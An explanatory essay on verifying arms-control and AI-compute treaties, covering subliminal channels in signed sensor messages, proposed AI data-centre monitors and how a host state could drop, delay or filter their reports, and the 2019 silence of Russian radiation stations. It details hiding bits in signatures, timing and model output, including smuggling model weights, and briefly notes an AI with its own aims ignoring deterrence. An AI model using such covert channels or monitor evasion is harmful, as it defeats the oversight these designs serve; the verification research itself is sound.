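The details of this story come from Simmons's recollections, and *Nuclear Command and Control* cites him for it. Klaus Schmeh, who retold the story on ScienceBlogs in 2018, had only a chapter to work from. Simmons wrote it about 20 years after the discovery, and its illustrations were based on notes he no longer understood. One of Schmeh's readers objected that SALT II did not require cutting Minuteman missiles, and Schmeh wondered whether Simmons had confused them with the MX, another American missile. By Simmons's account, the National Security Agency accepted that the trick worked in theory but thought it easy to prevent, and the United States dropped the plan because of its cost.

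Accounts also differ on the proposed signature scheme. *The Newton Channel*, by Anderson, Vaudenay and colleagues, describes it as based on the discrete logarithm problem, whose difficulty also protects Schnorr signatures. A commenter on Schmeh's post pointed instead to Rabin's scheme, which relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. In Rabin's scheme a message typically has four valid signatures, so the choice of signature can carry two bits. That would fit Simmons's recollection that the earliest channels could hide only a couple of bits. The mathematics does not depend on anyone's memory, and other cryptographers have since confirmed and extended it.

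### How the hidden channel works

Simmons published the idea in 1983 as the prisoners' problem. Two prisoners may exchange messages only if the warden can read them, and they insist on authenticating the messages because the warden might forge some. They use the authentication to pass a hidden message. In the treaty case, the host is the warden, and the prisoners are the sensor and the state that built it. Simmons called the hidden route a subliminal channel. It is a kind of covert channel, any way of hiding extra information in a message meant to carry only agreed content.

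Suppose the sensor secretly has two encryption keys, and the host's key decrypts a 64-bit block made with either one to the same reading. The sensor uses the first key to send a hidden 0 and the second to send a hidden 1. The host decrypts the block, finds the expected reading followed by 16 zeros, and forwards the block. The receiver knows both encryption keys, so it encrypts the reading with each and sees which result matches the block.

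The trick weakens the authentication. There are now 2^49 valid blocks instead of 2^48, so a random forgery succeeds once in 32,768 tries. In general, a channel with r bits of authentication can hide h bits if the two sides accept only r − h bits of authentication:

```
Chance that a random forgery passes = 2^−(r − h)

r = 16, h = 0      1 in 65,536
r = 16, h = 1      1 in 32,768
r = 16, h = 10     1 in 64
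r = 16, h = 16     every forgery passes
```

Ten bits are enough to number 1,000 silos, since 2^10 is 1,024. A sensor that can hide only two bits per message needs five messages. In Schmeh's summary each unit had a serial number, and only the Americans knew which silo it belonged to, so the Soviets could presumably have matched successive reports from the same unit. Suppose the builders had managed to store the silo's number, 613, in one of them. In binary, 613 is 1001100101, which the unit sends two digits at a time:

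| Report | Hidden bits | Silo numbers still possible | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 512 to 767 | 256 |
| 2 | 01 | 576 to 639 | 64 |
| 3 | 10 | 608 to 623 | 16 |
| 4 | 01 | 612 to 615 | 4 |
| 5 | 01 | 613 | 1 |

All 1,000 units could do this at once, so five rounds of reports would locate every unit. Moving the missiles afterwards would not help much, because the sensors would stay in place. Each new round of permitted full-or-empty bits would give Moscow an up-to-date map of 100 targets instead of 1,000.

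### Signatures with room to spare

With some digital signatures, the sender doesn't have to give up any authentication. Simmons used ElGamal's scheme, in which the signer picks a fresh number k for every signature. Leaving out the moduli, the steps are:

```
Keys                  secret u, public w^u
Pick k                x = w^k
Solve for y           m = u·x + k·y
Signature on m        (x, y)
Recovering k          k = (m − u·x) / y
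```

The signer is supposed to pick k at random, but a dishonest signer can use a hidden message as k instead. Anyone who knows u can then recover the message with the last line, and the signature still passes the usual check. The hidden message can be about as long as the open one.

The receiver needs the secret key for this, and could also use it to forge signatures. This is a problem in a treaty, because the host could then dismiss any incriminating report as a forgery. Anderson and colleagues describe a slower method that doesn't require sharing the key. The signer tries different values of k until, for example, the last ten bits of x are the ones it wants to send. This takes about a thousand tries, and each additional bit doubles that number.

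They also found an intermediate method, the Newton channel, which gives away only part of the key. With the US government's example numbers for its Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA), ElGamal's scheme could carry somewhat over 160 hidden bits per signature this way. DSA itself blocks the Newton channel, but not the search for a suitable k. The title of a paper by Simmons (1994), *Subliminal Communication is Easy Using the DSA*, sums up his view of sharing the key.

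### A checkpoint, field by field

In an AI treaty, a signing device that the host built itself poses little risk to the host. But a sealed device that the verifier built, alone or jointly with the host, might leak any information it collects on site. Even a very short message could carry a secret, since an encryption key fits in 32 bytes and the number of chips in a building fits in about three.

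The table lists the parts of a checkpoint message and what a dishonest device could do with each. It assumes the host can read the log's entries, which several of the checks require.

| Part | Freedom left to the device | What the host can do |
|---|---|---|
| Log name | None | Compare it with the agreed name |
| Number of entries | 10 bits, if the device may add up to 1,023 filler entries | Require a fixed number per hour |
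| Root hash | About 10 bits for a thousand tries, if the device may vary an entry | Recompute the root and control any random values in the entries |
| Consistency proof | None | Recompute it |
| Timestamp, if present | The last few digits | Require a full hour |
| Signature | Up to about 31 bytes with Ed25519 and 2,300 with ML-DSA-44, if the receiver has the private key | Demand a scheme with only one valid signature, or take part in the signing |
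| Time of sending | Nearly 12 bits, if the device may choose any second of the hour | Send every checkpoint at a fixed minute |

The host should also reject any extra signature line. Software ignores signature lines from signers it doesn't recognize, so an extra line could contain anything.

The entries determine the root hash, so a device that can influence the entries can hide a message in the root. A careful designer would add a random value to each entry, so that a witness can't guess a record such as "rack 14, off" from its hash. If the device picks these values itself, it can try different ones until the root ends in the bits of its message. The host will recompute the root and find it correct. To prevent this, the host could supply the random values after the device has committed to its readings.

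The signature has the most room for hidden content, and quantum-resistant schemes add more. An ML-DSA-44 signature has over 70 times as much as an Ed25519 signature. *Nuclear Command and Control* recommends a completely deterministic scheme such as RSA, in which the signer makes no random choice. With a properly made RSA key and fixed formatting, each message has exactly one valid signature, so a host that has verified the signature knows that nothing is hidden in it.

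Ed25519 is also deterministic, but only because its specification requires the signer to compute the fresh number from the message and the private key. A signature made with any other number passes the same check. The host would need the private key to tell the difference, and with that key it could forge checkpoints. Asking the device to sign the same message twice doesn't help, since a dishonest device can repeat its first signature. ML-DSA has a deterministic version with the same weakness. RSA avoids the problem, but a large quantum computer could break it.

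In *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature*, Desmedt (1988) proposed that the host take part in the signing as an "active warden". In his signature protocol, the signer first commits to a random number without revealing it. The warden then sends its own random number and checks that the signer uses the product of the two. Neither side can control the result alone, and the warden never learns the private key. A similar exchange works for Ed25519, with a sum in place of the product. Desmedt noted that a signer could still hide a few bits in its choice of public key, but only once, because the key stays the same.

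Under the joint procedure, a treaty device can no longer sign its log without the host, so during a cut like the one in the 72-hour example, the host could also stop the hourly signatures. To avoid this, the device could sign every hour by itself for the record kept on site, where inspectors would later check the signatures, and use the joint procedure only for the copy that goes abroad.

None of this covers the timing or the physical form of the signal, as Desmedt acknowledged. nacicankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* cites a maximum of 81,913 hidden bits per second from packet timing alone on a one-gigabit line. An hourly checkpoint leaves far less room for hidden bits, and the host can use its control of the wires to reduce that room further. It can copy the checkpoint onto its own equipment and send it at an agreed minute. The copying is a simple form of the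 scrubbing that designers now propose for AI data centres.

A computer can run the checks in well under a second. A treaty could therefore allow the host five minutes to inspect each checkpoint and count it as late after that. The host could not plausibly blame a longer delay on fear of espionage. The device could still send one bit an hour by not producing a checkpoint. The host would notice, so Desmedt does not count such a bit as subliminal. The receiver could not rely on it either, because nobody abroad could tell a checkpoint the device never signed from one the host blocked.

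## Proposed AI data-centre monitors and their missing outside link

Naci Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, helped produce two detailed designs for AI data-centre monitors. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that records all traffic in and out of a site. Cankaya's working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* fits similar equipment into a complete inspection system. Both designs tightly control what the verifier's equipment can send out of the building, but neither settles how those messages reach the verifier.

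### From the network tap to the edge of the site

Cankaya assumes the worst case, in which the data centre's operator and the host government work together. The government therefore also controls anything the operator controls.

The monitors sit on the cables that connect the AI chips with the outside world. A hidden training run need not send anything over those cables while it is under way, but its results have to leave the site before anyone elsewhere can use them. A network tap intercepts the traffic, and a unit that the verifier trusts turns each group of packets into a hash. Only the hashes go to the verifier, by this route:

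```
1  Hashing unit (verifier's)    hashes each group of packets
2  First splitter               gives the operator a copy of the hashes
3  Gateway (operator's)         receives the hashes, re-times them, sends them on
4  Second splitter              gives the hashing unit a copy of what was sent on
5  Line to the verifier         left open
```

In its simplest form, a splitter is two glass fibres fused together so that light entering one leaves through both. It has no electronics in which anyone could hide a function, and both sides can inspect it under a microscope. The first splitter lets the operator read everything the hashing unit sends. Since the operator has its own copy of the traffic, it can compute the same hashes and compare them with the unit's.

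Correct hashes could still carry a hidden message in their timing or in the physical properties of the light. The operator's gateway therefore converts the light to an electrical signal and back into fresh light, and forwards the hashes in batches or at random times. Cankaya calls the result sanitized egress. But the gateway could alter or drop hashes, so the second splitter returns a copy of the gateway's output to the hashing unit, which compares the copy with what it sent, so that neither side has to trust the other's chips.

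In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, each hash covers 150 packets, and each packet carries one token (a word or piece of a word) of an AI model's answer. If one answer has 120 tokens and the next has 70, the first hash covers the whole first answer and 30 tokens of the second. The operator keeps the traffic and a record of which answers went into which hash. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random and asks the operator to produce the traffic behind them. In Cankaya's working paper, the operator feeds that traffic into an isolated facility on the site, where computers belonging to each side rerun the AI work. The facility releases a verdict only if the computers agree.

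The 2026 gateway also uses random numbers that both sides help to generate to rewrite the parts of ordinary packets where a dishonest operator could hide messages. A larger leak remains in the AI's answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 chips could hide about 40 megabits per second in small variations of its output, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Replaying the computations exactly could prevent most of this leakage. The team has simulated the packet rewriting in software, but the hardware still has to be built and tested.

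### A dropped hash and no way to report it

If the gateway drops 100 hashes, the hashing unit finds them missing from the copy it gets back, but it can only send an alarm out of the building through that same gateway. Cankaya lists a secure alarm channel among the open research questions. The unit could signal a problem by going silent, but from abroad this would look the same as a cut cable. If a router ten kilometres down the line drops the hashes instead, neither splitter detects the loss.

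If the verifier is abroad, its challenges also have to get into the country and the verdicts have to get out. An operator that does not want to answer a challenge can claim it never arrived. A host that has failed an audit has a strong incentive to block the verdict and blame the network, so a treaty would have to count a missing verdict as a failed audit, at least after a deadline.

Cankaya acknowledges the gap in a list of questions for readers, writing that the working paper has not yet addressed what "verifier" means on a technical level and asking, "Where is this entity?" The version on the forum LessWrong, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, contains the same question. The readers' comments below it are about other matters, such as false alarms, exact replay and training runs spread over several data centres.

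### Why the hashes carry no time

A time on each hash could carry hidden bits, as the timestamp on a checkpoint could, and almost 20 of them if the hashing unit recorded microseconds. Cankaya and colleagues therefore leave the time out and have each side note when it receives the hashes. They expect both sides to receive them "at practically the same time".

That is true if both receivers are close to the splitter. If the verifier's receiver is abroad, the host can delay the hashes just as it could delay checkpoints. The host even has a pretext, because the gateway is supposed to hold hashes back for a while.

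The gateway can also hide a pause in traffic by delaying hashes unevenly. Suppose the chips serve customers from 12:00 to 13:00 and then spend two hours on a forbidden computation that sends nothing over the tapped cables. If the gateway spreads the first hour's hashes over three hours, the verifier abroad sees light traffic throughout instead of a busy hour followed by a suspicious gap. The declared work is still less than the chips could have done in three hours, but the operator can blame weak demand.

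A timestamp that gives only the full hour would limit this without reopening the leak. For a tighter check, the verifier could send the unit a random number that it must include in its next signed message. If the reply arrives two seconds later by the verifier's clock, the message is at most two seconds old.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a related method for locating AI chips. A chip answers queries from servers around the world, and the response times show roughly where it is. Delay can make the chip appear farther from a server than it is, but never closer. Both methods need a working connection in each direction, so a host can stop them by cutting it.

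### Sampling from what arrives

The verifier does not have to check every hash. If a share p of the records is false and the verifier checks k of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is

```
1 − (1 − p)^k

p = 0.001, k = 3,200:    1 − 0.999^3200 = 0.96
```

If 0.1 percent of the records are false, the verifier has a 96 percent chance of detecting it with 3,200 challenges. That chance is the same for a million records as for a trillion, which makes the method practical for a very large site. Cankaya's working paper puts the chance at 63 percent with 1,000 challenges and 99.995 percent with 10,000.

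The formula assumes that every record has the same chance of being picked. The verifier can only pick from the commitments it has received, and the host knows which records are false. If the host blocks the hashes of some false records and lets the rest through, the same 3,200 challenges achieve much less:

| Share of the false records whose hashes the host blocks | Chance that 3,200 challenges catch one |
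|---|---|
| None | 96 percent |
| Half | 80 percent |
| Nine tenths | 27 percent |
| All | 0 |

Issuing more challenges does not solve the problem in the last row, because every record the verifier can pick is genuine and the audit will find nothing wrong however long it continues. Cankaya argues that the verifier would notice if hashes were missing, which is surely right if they stop altogether. A drop in their number is harder to interpret, because traffic rises and falls with demand.

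### A verifier's proxy and signed roots

Cankaya raises two possible remedies as questions. One is to place a proxy for the verifier near or inside the site. The other is to have the taps sign the roots of Merkle mountain ranges, so that the operator can't drop commitments unnoticed. A Merkle mountain range is a row of complete Merkle trees, which suits a list that keeps growing. Seven hashes, for example, form trees of four, two and one, and a single root covers all three trees.

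The verifier can use signed roots to detect when the gateway drops only some of the hashes. Suppose the hashing unit has produced 1,000 hashes and the gateway drops numbers 501 to 600. The next root covers all 1,000, but the verifier has only 900 and can't reproduce it. The host then has to hand over the missing hashes or block all later roots too. The verifier can treat any hash it never receives as a failed check, which restores the 96 percent.

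A signed root and the number of hashes are effectively a checkpoint, and sending them instead of the hashes makes the message much smaller. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a site with 100,000 chips could produce up to 200 petabytes of hashes a year by hashing every packet separately. Hashing 100 packets at a time would still produce about 230 gigabytes an hour. An hourly checkpoint covering a year of those hashes, with an Ed25519 signature and the longest consistency proof, takes about 1.6 kilobytes.

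The hashes can then stay on the site. A verifier abroad that has only the latest checkpoint can pick random entry numbers, and the operator has to produce each hash, the traffic behind it and the proof that it is in the tree. Keeping the hashes on the site also protects the operator's customers. If each hash covered a single token, a verifier with the hashes could recover every answer by hashing all of the roughly 200,000 tokens in a model's vocabulary and looking for matches. Cankaya and colleagues recommend putting at least ten tokens in each packet or hashing many packets together, but keeping the hashes on the site is safer still.

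A proxy would do most of the remaining work. It could receive the hashes over a short cable that both sides can inspect, record the time by its own clock, issue challenges and collect verdicts. The host could no longer delay or filter these exchanges on a long-distance line. But the proxy would still be on the host's territory, and its reports to the outside would have to cross the host's network unless it were somewhere with its own protected link, such as an embassy. The host might also control its electricity. Cankaya lists the taps' power supply among the unsolved problems.

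Even so, with both remedies in place, the verifier's equipment would hold the log and the signing key, and the host would be in its weakest position, controlling only the wires.

### What other proposals assume about the link

Cankaya's designs need a regular flow of data to the verifier. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a survey of verification methods, mostly avoids this. Under its proposals, the operator may physically limit what monitoring devices can transmit, in many cases by disconnecting them from the internet altogether. This prevents the devices from leaking secrets and the verifier from signalling many of them at once, which might be a way to sabotage the site. For sensors that measure the chips' power use, the survey proposes that inspectors read the records on site under the operator's supervision, as nuclear inspectors do.

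A host gains nothing from controlling the network when there is no line to cut, but the unprotected interval is much longer. If inspectors come once a month, the outside world can be a month behind, and a host can lengthen the wait by delaying a visa. During that time nobody abroad knows what is in the records, even if they are safe in a sealed box.

Baker and colleagues do recognise that a state could block or alter messages when the sender is a human whistleblower. They add that encryption does not help someone whose computer is compromised or who is under video surveillance. They propose a building near the operator's offices that the verifier secures and that many employees must visit regularly, so that a visit does not identify anyone as a whistleblower. The building would also need some way to pass on what employees report there.

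Scher and Thiergart's main alternative to remote location checks is also physical access. Inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave the building. They argue more generally that such access can often replace technology that isn't ready. They also propose limiting the bandwidth between groups of chips and the outside, so that a group could answer text queries but not join a large training run spread over many sites. A checkpoint of a few kilobytes would fit within any such limit.

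Cankaya and colleagues also build on a 2025 report by Harack and co-authors at the University of Oxford, which introduced "digital perimeters" that commit to a cluster's traffic. These commitments must also be delivered, since a commitment does not bind the operator until someone else has it.

### Deterring a state that wants to stay hidden

A channel that no state can block may be impossible to build. Cankaya's threat model offers a way to manage without one. It follows the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, who studied what they called covert adversaries, attackers who will cheat only if they expect to get away with it. In Cankaya's summary, cheating is not worthwhile for such an attacker if

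```
chance of detection × cost of getting caught  >  expected gain
```

A covert attacker fails the first time the verifier catches it, while an openly hostile one can keep trying. A treaty can therefore rely on a channel that the host is able to block, as long as the verifier would notice the blocking. This requires sending checkpoints on a fixed schedule, so that a missing one is obvious, and signing them with a key the host can't reach, so that it can't forge replacements. A state that wants to be seen as compliant would then let the checkpoints through.

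### Faults that look like cheating

The main difficulty is what Cankaya, in the same working paper, calls the attribution problem. A hash that fails to match does not show whether someone cheated, a cosmic ray flipped a bit or the checking software made a mistake. A host that can blame malfunctions has less to fear from detection, but the agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every malfunction as a violation. From published data on one of Meta's training runs, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a site with 200,000 chips has about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day, or one every 15 minutes.

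One reader of the LessWrong version expected the AI programs meant to inspect the records to raise so many false alarms that a cheating state could persuade the verifier to ignore them. Another added that the cheater could then hide among the false alarms and would no longer need to evade the checks. The second reader thought collecting evidence was an engineering problem, but did not see what anyone could build to fix attribution.

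A missing checkpoint is less ambiguous than a suspicious pattern in AI traffic, because nobody can dispute that it is missing. Only the cause is in doubt, and a second route out of the country makes that much easier to determine. Suppose a site's line fails by accident for 12 hours once a year, and the host would deliberately cut it once in ten years. When the line goes down, the chance that the host cut it is 0.1 / (0.1 + 1), or 9 percent. If a second route fails just as often, for unrelated reasons, accidental failures of the two would overlap only about once in 365 years. The chance that the host is responsible when both are down is therefore 97 percent.

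The difference between one route and two could decide whether deterrence works. Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties for ambiguous cases. If the full penalty is five times what the host gains by cheating, and the verifier scales the penalty to its confidence, the expected penalty is less than half the gain with one route and almost five times the gain with two. These figures are only illustrative, and the calculation fails if both routes depend on the same power supply or cable duct.

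The host could also cut the line every few weeks during the first year, while it has nothing to hide, so that the verifier comes to regard outages as normal. A treaty could prevent this by setting a fixed allowance for outages of any cause, say 24 hours per quarter, and treating any outage beyond it as a violation in itself. Cankaya proposes a similar budget for a different purpose, to stop the verifier's equipment from leaking information through deliberate faults. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty can define a refusal to cooperate as a procedural violation, and that nuclear inspectors may presume that such a refusal hides a real one. With a fixed allowance, nobody would have to prove that an outage was deliberate, although an honest state with poor cables would have to pay for better ones.

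The verifier still needs a procedure within the allowance. Cankaya calls for agreed steps of increasing disclosure that end in a finding of either error or malice, but leaves others to design them. Baker and colleagues list some steps, starting with a request for clarification and a focused investigation. More intrusive inspections follow and, in extreme cases, a demand that the operator switch off some or all of its AI chips while the investigation continues.

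### A state that blocks openly

None of this deters a state that does not mind if others notice. Such a state might suspend the agreement, declare a security emergency or take the whole country offline. Detection is then certain, so deterrence depends entirely on how severe the consequences are and how soon they come. In a footnote to the LessWrong version, Cankaya adds that the consequences have to come in time. If a forbidden training run takes 60 days and the procedure for imposing a penalty takes 90, the state has the finished model a month before it is penalised, even if the verifier noticed the first missing checkpoint within an hour.

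One idea in Baker and colleagues' survey would automatically penalise a host for stopping the log. AI chips would periodically send out certificates of their work, and would limit their own performance if no confirmation of receipt came back in time. A host that blocked the connection would therefore slow down its own data centre.

However, a broken cable could idle an honest site, and the verifier would have something close to the power to shut down another country's AI industry. Baker and colleagues describe a milder version in which the host's own chips issue the confirmations and the verifier only watches, but then the host can keep its chips running when the connection is cut. Both versions also need security features that the host can't disable. According to the survey, those in current chips are unlikely to be robust enough, and replacing four million of Nvidia's H100 chips would cost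 120 billion dollars.

A reader of the LessWrong version noted that deterrence has the same limit for an AI system with aims of its own, which might not care whether anyone catches it later. A government that expects the forbidden model to give it a decisive lead might likewise accept any sanctions that follow. In that case, a visible gap would give other states only an early warning.

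## Test-ban stations in Russia that fell silent in 2019

In August 2019, days after a nuclear accident at a Russian missile test site, several radiation monitoring stations in Russia stopped sending data to the test-ban treaty organization in Vienna. Russian officials blamed network problems. The outage is probably the closest real case to a host state cutting off treaty sensors and calling it a fault. People outside Russia could see that data was missing but could not prove why.

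### How readings reach Vienna

The stations monitor compliance with the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1996 and which bans all nuclear explosions. The CTBTO, in Vienna, collects their data. It is still a preparatory commission because the treaty is not in force. According to University of Alaska Fairbanks' *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system* (2026), the finished network will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries, and about 90 percent of it is complete. Most stations record vibrations in the ground, the sea or the air, much like the seismometers Simmons worked on. The other 80 are radionuclide stations, which sample the air for radioactive particles and gases.

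Member states, not the CTBTO, own the stations and appoint the operators, which may be government agencies, armed forces, research institutes or companies. *The Commission's Global Communications Infrastructure IV* (2025), a CTBTO notice to possible suppliers, explains that the organization has no staff at the remote sites. It relies on local contacts who help out of goodwill, and some of them first have to travel to the station.

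In 2007, data travelled from the stations to Vienna over 210 satellite circuits, as well as leased international lines and VPNs over the internet, according to *The Global Communication Infrastructure of the International Monitoring System* (2007). A satellite link avoids the host country's cables, but the host still controls the area around the terminal and decides whether to license it.

The current network connects 273 sites. It also receives data from ten independent subnetworks, in which a member state collects readings from several stations at its own hub before forwarding them to Vienna. The state can delay or withhold the data from all those stations at the hub.

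Signatures should at least stop the host from altering data on the way. The CTBTO runs its own system for issuing digital certificates, which it sought to replace in *Public Key Infrastructure Replacement, Migration, and managed Support Services* (2026). It is less clear how much of the data is signed. The 2025 notice marks the e-mails from radionuclide stations as authenticated, but not the protocol for continuous data, which the seismic and acoustic stations use. The notice does not define "authenticated", so the word may refer only to how computers log in to each other.

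The contract for the current network, the third since 1998, ends on 30 June 2028. The CTBTO wants the fourth generation to have backup routes that include satellites, portable links it can order at short notice, and a connection from every station to a reserve data centre. In *Challenges of building a cost-effective, resilient and secure network in Today's world*, Mfondoum, Linn and Saifulin of the CTBTO count more than 600 links in over 100 countries. They see an opportunity in low-orbit satellites and quantum-resistant encryption, but warn that national regulations may limit what the organization can install. In June 2026, the CTBTO's procurement page for the project, *Global Communications Infrastructure IV*, still listed only the 2025 notice.

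### Backfilling

When a line fails, the station stores its data and sends them once the line is back. The CTBTO calls these late arrivals backfilled data. They share bandwidth with new readings, which the organization wants sent first. If a line has twice the capacity that a station normally uses, clearing a ten-day backlog takes another ten days. A treaty log would not have this problem, because its newest checkpoint and one consistency proof cover the whole gap in a few kilobytes.

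The CTBTO's strictest targets require a station to deliver 98 percent of its data over a year, and 97 percent within five minutes. The second target allows data to arrive late for 3 percent of the year, or almost eleven days. A host could use the entire allowance in one stretch, whenever it chose. The allowance of 24 hours per quarter in the earlier example would be much tighter.

Long repairs are also normal in this network, so a station's ten-day silence proves nothing by itself. Many sites have unreliable electricity, and the planned contract would give the supplier up to two weeks to respond to a problem at a remote station.

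### August 2019, day by day

On 8 August an explosion at a military test site near Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed at least five people. Radiation in parts of the nearby city of Severodvinsk briefly rose 16-fold, according to the Russian weather service, Roshydromet. *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (Webb, 2019) reported that analysts at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had concluded from satellite images and ship-tracking data that Russia had been testing a nuclear-powered cruise missile. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov appeared to confirm this on 21 August.

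On 10 August the CTBTO announced that four of its stations had detected an event coinciding with the explosion. The same day, the radionuclide stations at Dubna and Kirov, the two closest to the site, stopped sending data. Lassina Zerbo, then head of the CTBTO, later published a simulation of the plume. According to a Reuters report in The Moscow Times (2019), the simulation suggested that the two stations stopped transmitting just before any particles were likely to reach them.

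Two more stations, Zalesovo in southern Siberia and Bilibino in the far north-east, went silent on 13 August, according to VOA's *Radiation Monitoring Stations Offline After Mysterious Russian Blast* (2019).

The Wall Street Journal broke the story on 18 August. Russian officials had told the CTBTO that the stations had "communication and network issues". Two days later Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov told the news agency Interfax that sending the data was "strictly voluntary for any country". The two statements are compatible, but a state with a broken line has little reason to stress that it need not send anything.

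Also on 20 August, Zerbo announced that Bilibino and a station at Peleduy, in eastern Siberia, were working again and backfilling their data. He praised the Russian operators' "excellent cooperation", according to RFE/RL's *Silence At Russian Nuclear-Monitoring Stations Fuel Fears Over Extent Of Deadly Blast* (2019). Meduza's *Russian officials have openly acknowledged the country's August 8 nuclear blast* (2019) reported that Dubna and Kirov were still disconnected that day.

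Sources differ on how many stations went silent. The first reports gave two, and VOA gave four. Bushuev and Lasica (2019), in *What is Russia hiding after radioactive blast?*, named five, which matches Webb's figures: only two of Russia's seven radionuclide stations were sending data by 13 August. Most of the difference comes from Peleduy, because the press learned it had gone silent only when Zerbo announced that it was sending data again. The total number of Russian stations is also uncertain, since RFE/RL counted six. An Associated Press story summarized by the Stimson Center reported that the two stations known to be offline were back, but the two that had returned were Peleduy and Bilibino, thousands of kilometres from Nyonoksa. The two closest to Nyonoksa were still silent.

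None of these accounts describes what the backfilled data showed. The treaty's 184 signatories at the time had access to the network's data, so governments may know whether the data were complete or contained any trace of the accident, but the public record does not settle either question.

### Could five stations fail by chance?

Pollack (2019), in *Guest Post* on the blog Arms Control Wonk, reported a calculation by the scientist Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress. Dalnoki-Veress found it extraordinarily unlikely that five stations would independently go quiet within days of each other, and even less likely that they would do so within days of a nearby radiological accident. Pollack gave only the conclusion, but the calculation is easy to approximate.

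Let p be the chance that a station is silent on a given day. If the seven stations fail independently, the chance that at least five are silent is

```
21·p^5·(1−p)^2 + 7·p^6·(1−p) + p^7

p = 0.02      about 1 in 15 million
p = 0.10      about 1 in 5,700
```

The 21 is the number of ways to choose five stations out of seven. The first value of p matches a station that just meets the 98 percent target. The second assumes much less reliable equipment, but five stations would still be silent together on only about one day in 16 years.

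The calculation's weak point is its assumption that the stations fail independently. If they share a link that is down for nine hours a year, or 0.1 percent of the time, five stations would fall silent together about 15,000 times as often as they would with independent failures at p = 0.02. The calculation rules out five separate faults, but not a single fault that affected all five stations.

Some shared causes fit the facts poorly. A failure at the centre of the CTBTO's network would probably have cut off stations in other countries too, but the reports mention only Russian ones. A broken link at a Russian hub would have stopped every station behind it at about the same time. Because radionuclide stations send their measurements daily, those stops could appear up to a day apart, but Dubna and Kirov stopped three days before Zalesovo and Bilibino. A single technical fault could explain the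 pattern only if it reached stations at different times, as a faulty software update might.

Bushuev and Lasica reported that Russia's Defence Ministry ran all the stations, with funding from the CTBTO. Several could therefore have gone silent because the ministry maintained them poorly or because it ordered them to stop. It had a possible motive for such an order. The Moscow Times' *Russia Says It Won't Share Rocket Explosion Data as Suspicions Swirl* (2019) cites an unnamed source in the nuclear industry, who told the news site Znak.com that the stations may have stopped to hide the mix of isotopes. That mix could have helped foreign experts work out the engine's design.

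Made-up but plausible numbers can illustrate how strongly the timing suggests a deliberate cut. If a technical fault silences several Russian stations once every five years, the chance that one starts within five days of a particular nuclear accident is 1 in 365. If Russia would deliberately silence its stations after one such accident in ten, a deliberate cut is about 36 times as likely as a fault. If it would do so after only one accident in 365, the two explanations are equally likely.

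Roshydromet later named four isotopes it had detected in Severodvinsk, which seems unlike a government trying to hide them. Pollack still thought it very unlikely that the stations had gone silent by coincidence, partly because the list confirmed nuclear fission but revealed little else about the engine. A deliberate cut seems the better explanation, but the evidence is circumstantial, and no procedure could have forced Russia to produce more.

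### What late data can and cannot repair

Anne Pellegrino, an expert at Middlebury, told Bushuev and Lasica that the stations had probably kept recording data without transmitting it. If so, and if the stations signed the data at the time with keys the host country could not use, sending the stored data later could restore the full record, and the signatures would prove that it had not been altered.

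The outcome is different if the stations stopped measuring. Suppose a filter at Kirov caught particles from the accident on 12 August, but the staff didn't measure it until ten days later. Of the isotopes on Roshydromet's list, barium-140 has a half-life of almost 13 days, so 58 percent would remain, but strontium-91 has a half-life of about ten hours, so less than a ten-millionth would remain. CTBTO's *Radionuclide data processing and analysis* explains that the relative amounts of different isotopes can help date an explosion and show whether it took place underground, under water or in the air. A late measurement loses part of that information. If the station's pump was off on 12 August, there is no filter to measure, and nobody can sample that air again.

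| During the cut | What the late data can show |
|---|---|
| The station measured and signed as usual | The full record, but late |
| Staff kept the filters and measured them later | Only the isotopes that lasted long enough |
| The pump was off | Nothing about the air that passed |
| The host could use the signing key | Whatever the host chose to sign |

A valid signature does not show that the operator ran the station properly. Someone could block the air intake or swap a filter, and the detector would sign an accurate measurement of clean air. At a manual station, the staff handle the filters. CTBTO's *Technical Training for Russian-Speaking Station Operators of Radionuclide Monitoring Stations* announced a course on manual stations at Dubna in April 2026, which the organization arranged with the Russian Defence Ministry's Special Monitoring Service. A treaty data centre has the same weakness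 if the host's staff can disconnect the power meters or network taps that feed the log. Its sealed equipment would have to record any such disconnection and keep running through a network cut, presumably on batteries.

Backfilled data still arrives late. In 2019 other governments could learn that something had happened without waiting for the silent Russian stations, because they had data from the four stations that detected the explosion, satellite images and Roshydromet's own reports. A forbidden training run in an existing data centre gives outsiders fewer clues, so a delay in receiving the logs matters more.

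Checkpoints could have narrowed the dispute. If each station had sent a daily hash of its results, mixed with a random number to prevent guessing, Russia could have committed itself to the data while keeping the isotope mix secret. Any results it released on 20 August would have had to match the earlier hashes. Secrecy would then not have been a good reason to withhold the hashes. But the hashes would still have needed a working route out of the country, and a state can claim that a network failure blocked them along with the data.

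### A treaty that is not in force

Ryabkov's claim that sending data was voluntary had some legal basis. The treaty takes effect only once every state on a fixed list has ratified it, and several have not. A CTBTO spokesperson told Bushuev and Lasica in 2019 that the treaty was not yet binding because states such as North Korea and Iran had not ratified it. The Week's *Is Russia tampering with nuclear radiation sensors?* concluded from this that a silent station would not violate the treaty. Zerbo also referred to the network's "provisional operation status" when he thanked the Russian operators.

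Russia had a separate facility agreement with the CTBTO, which the organization dates to 27 December 2006. The agreement gave the work on Russian stations a legal basis, but the public argument in 2019 was about the treaty. The CTBTO treated the silence as a technical problem to solve with the operators. It needed Russia's help to get the stations back, so it had good reason to be polite.

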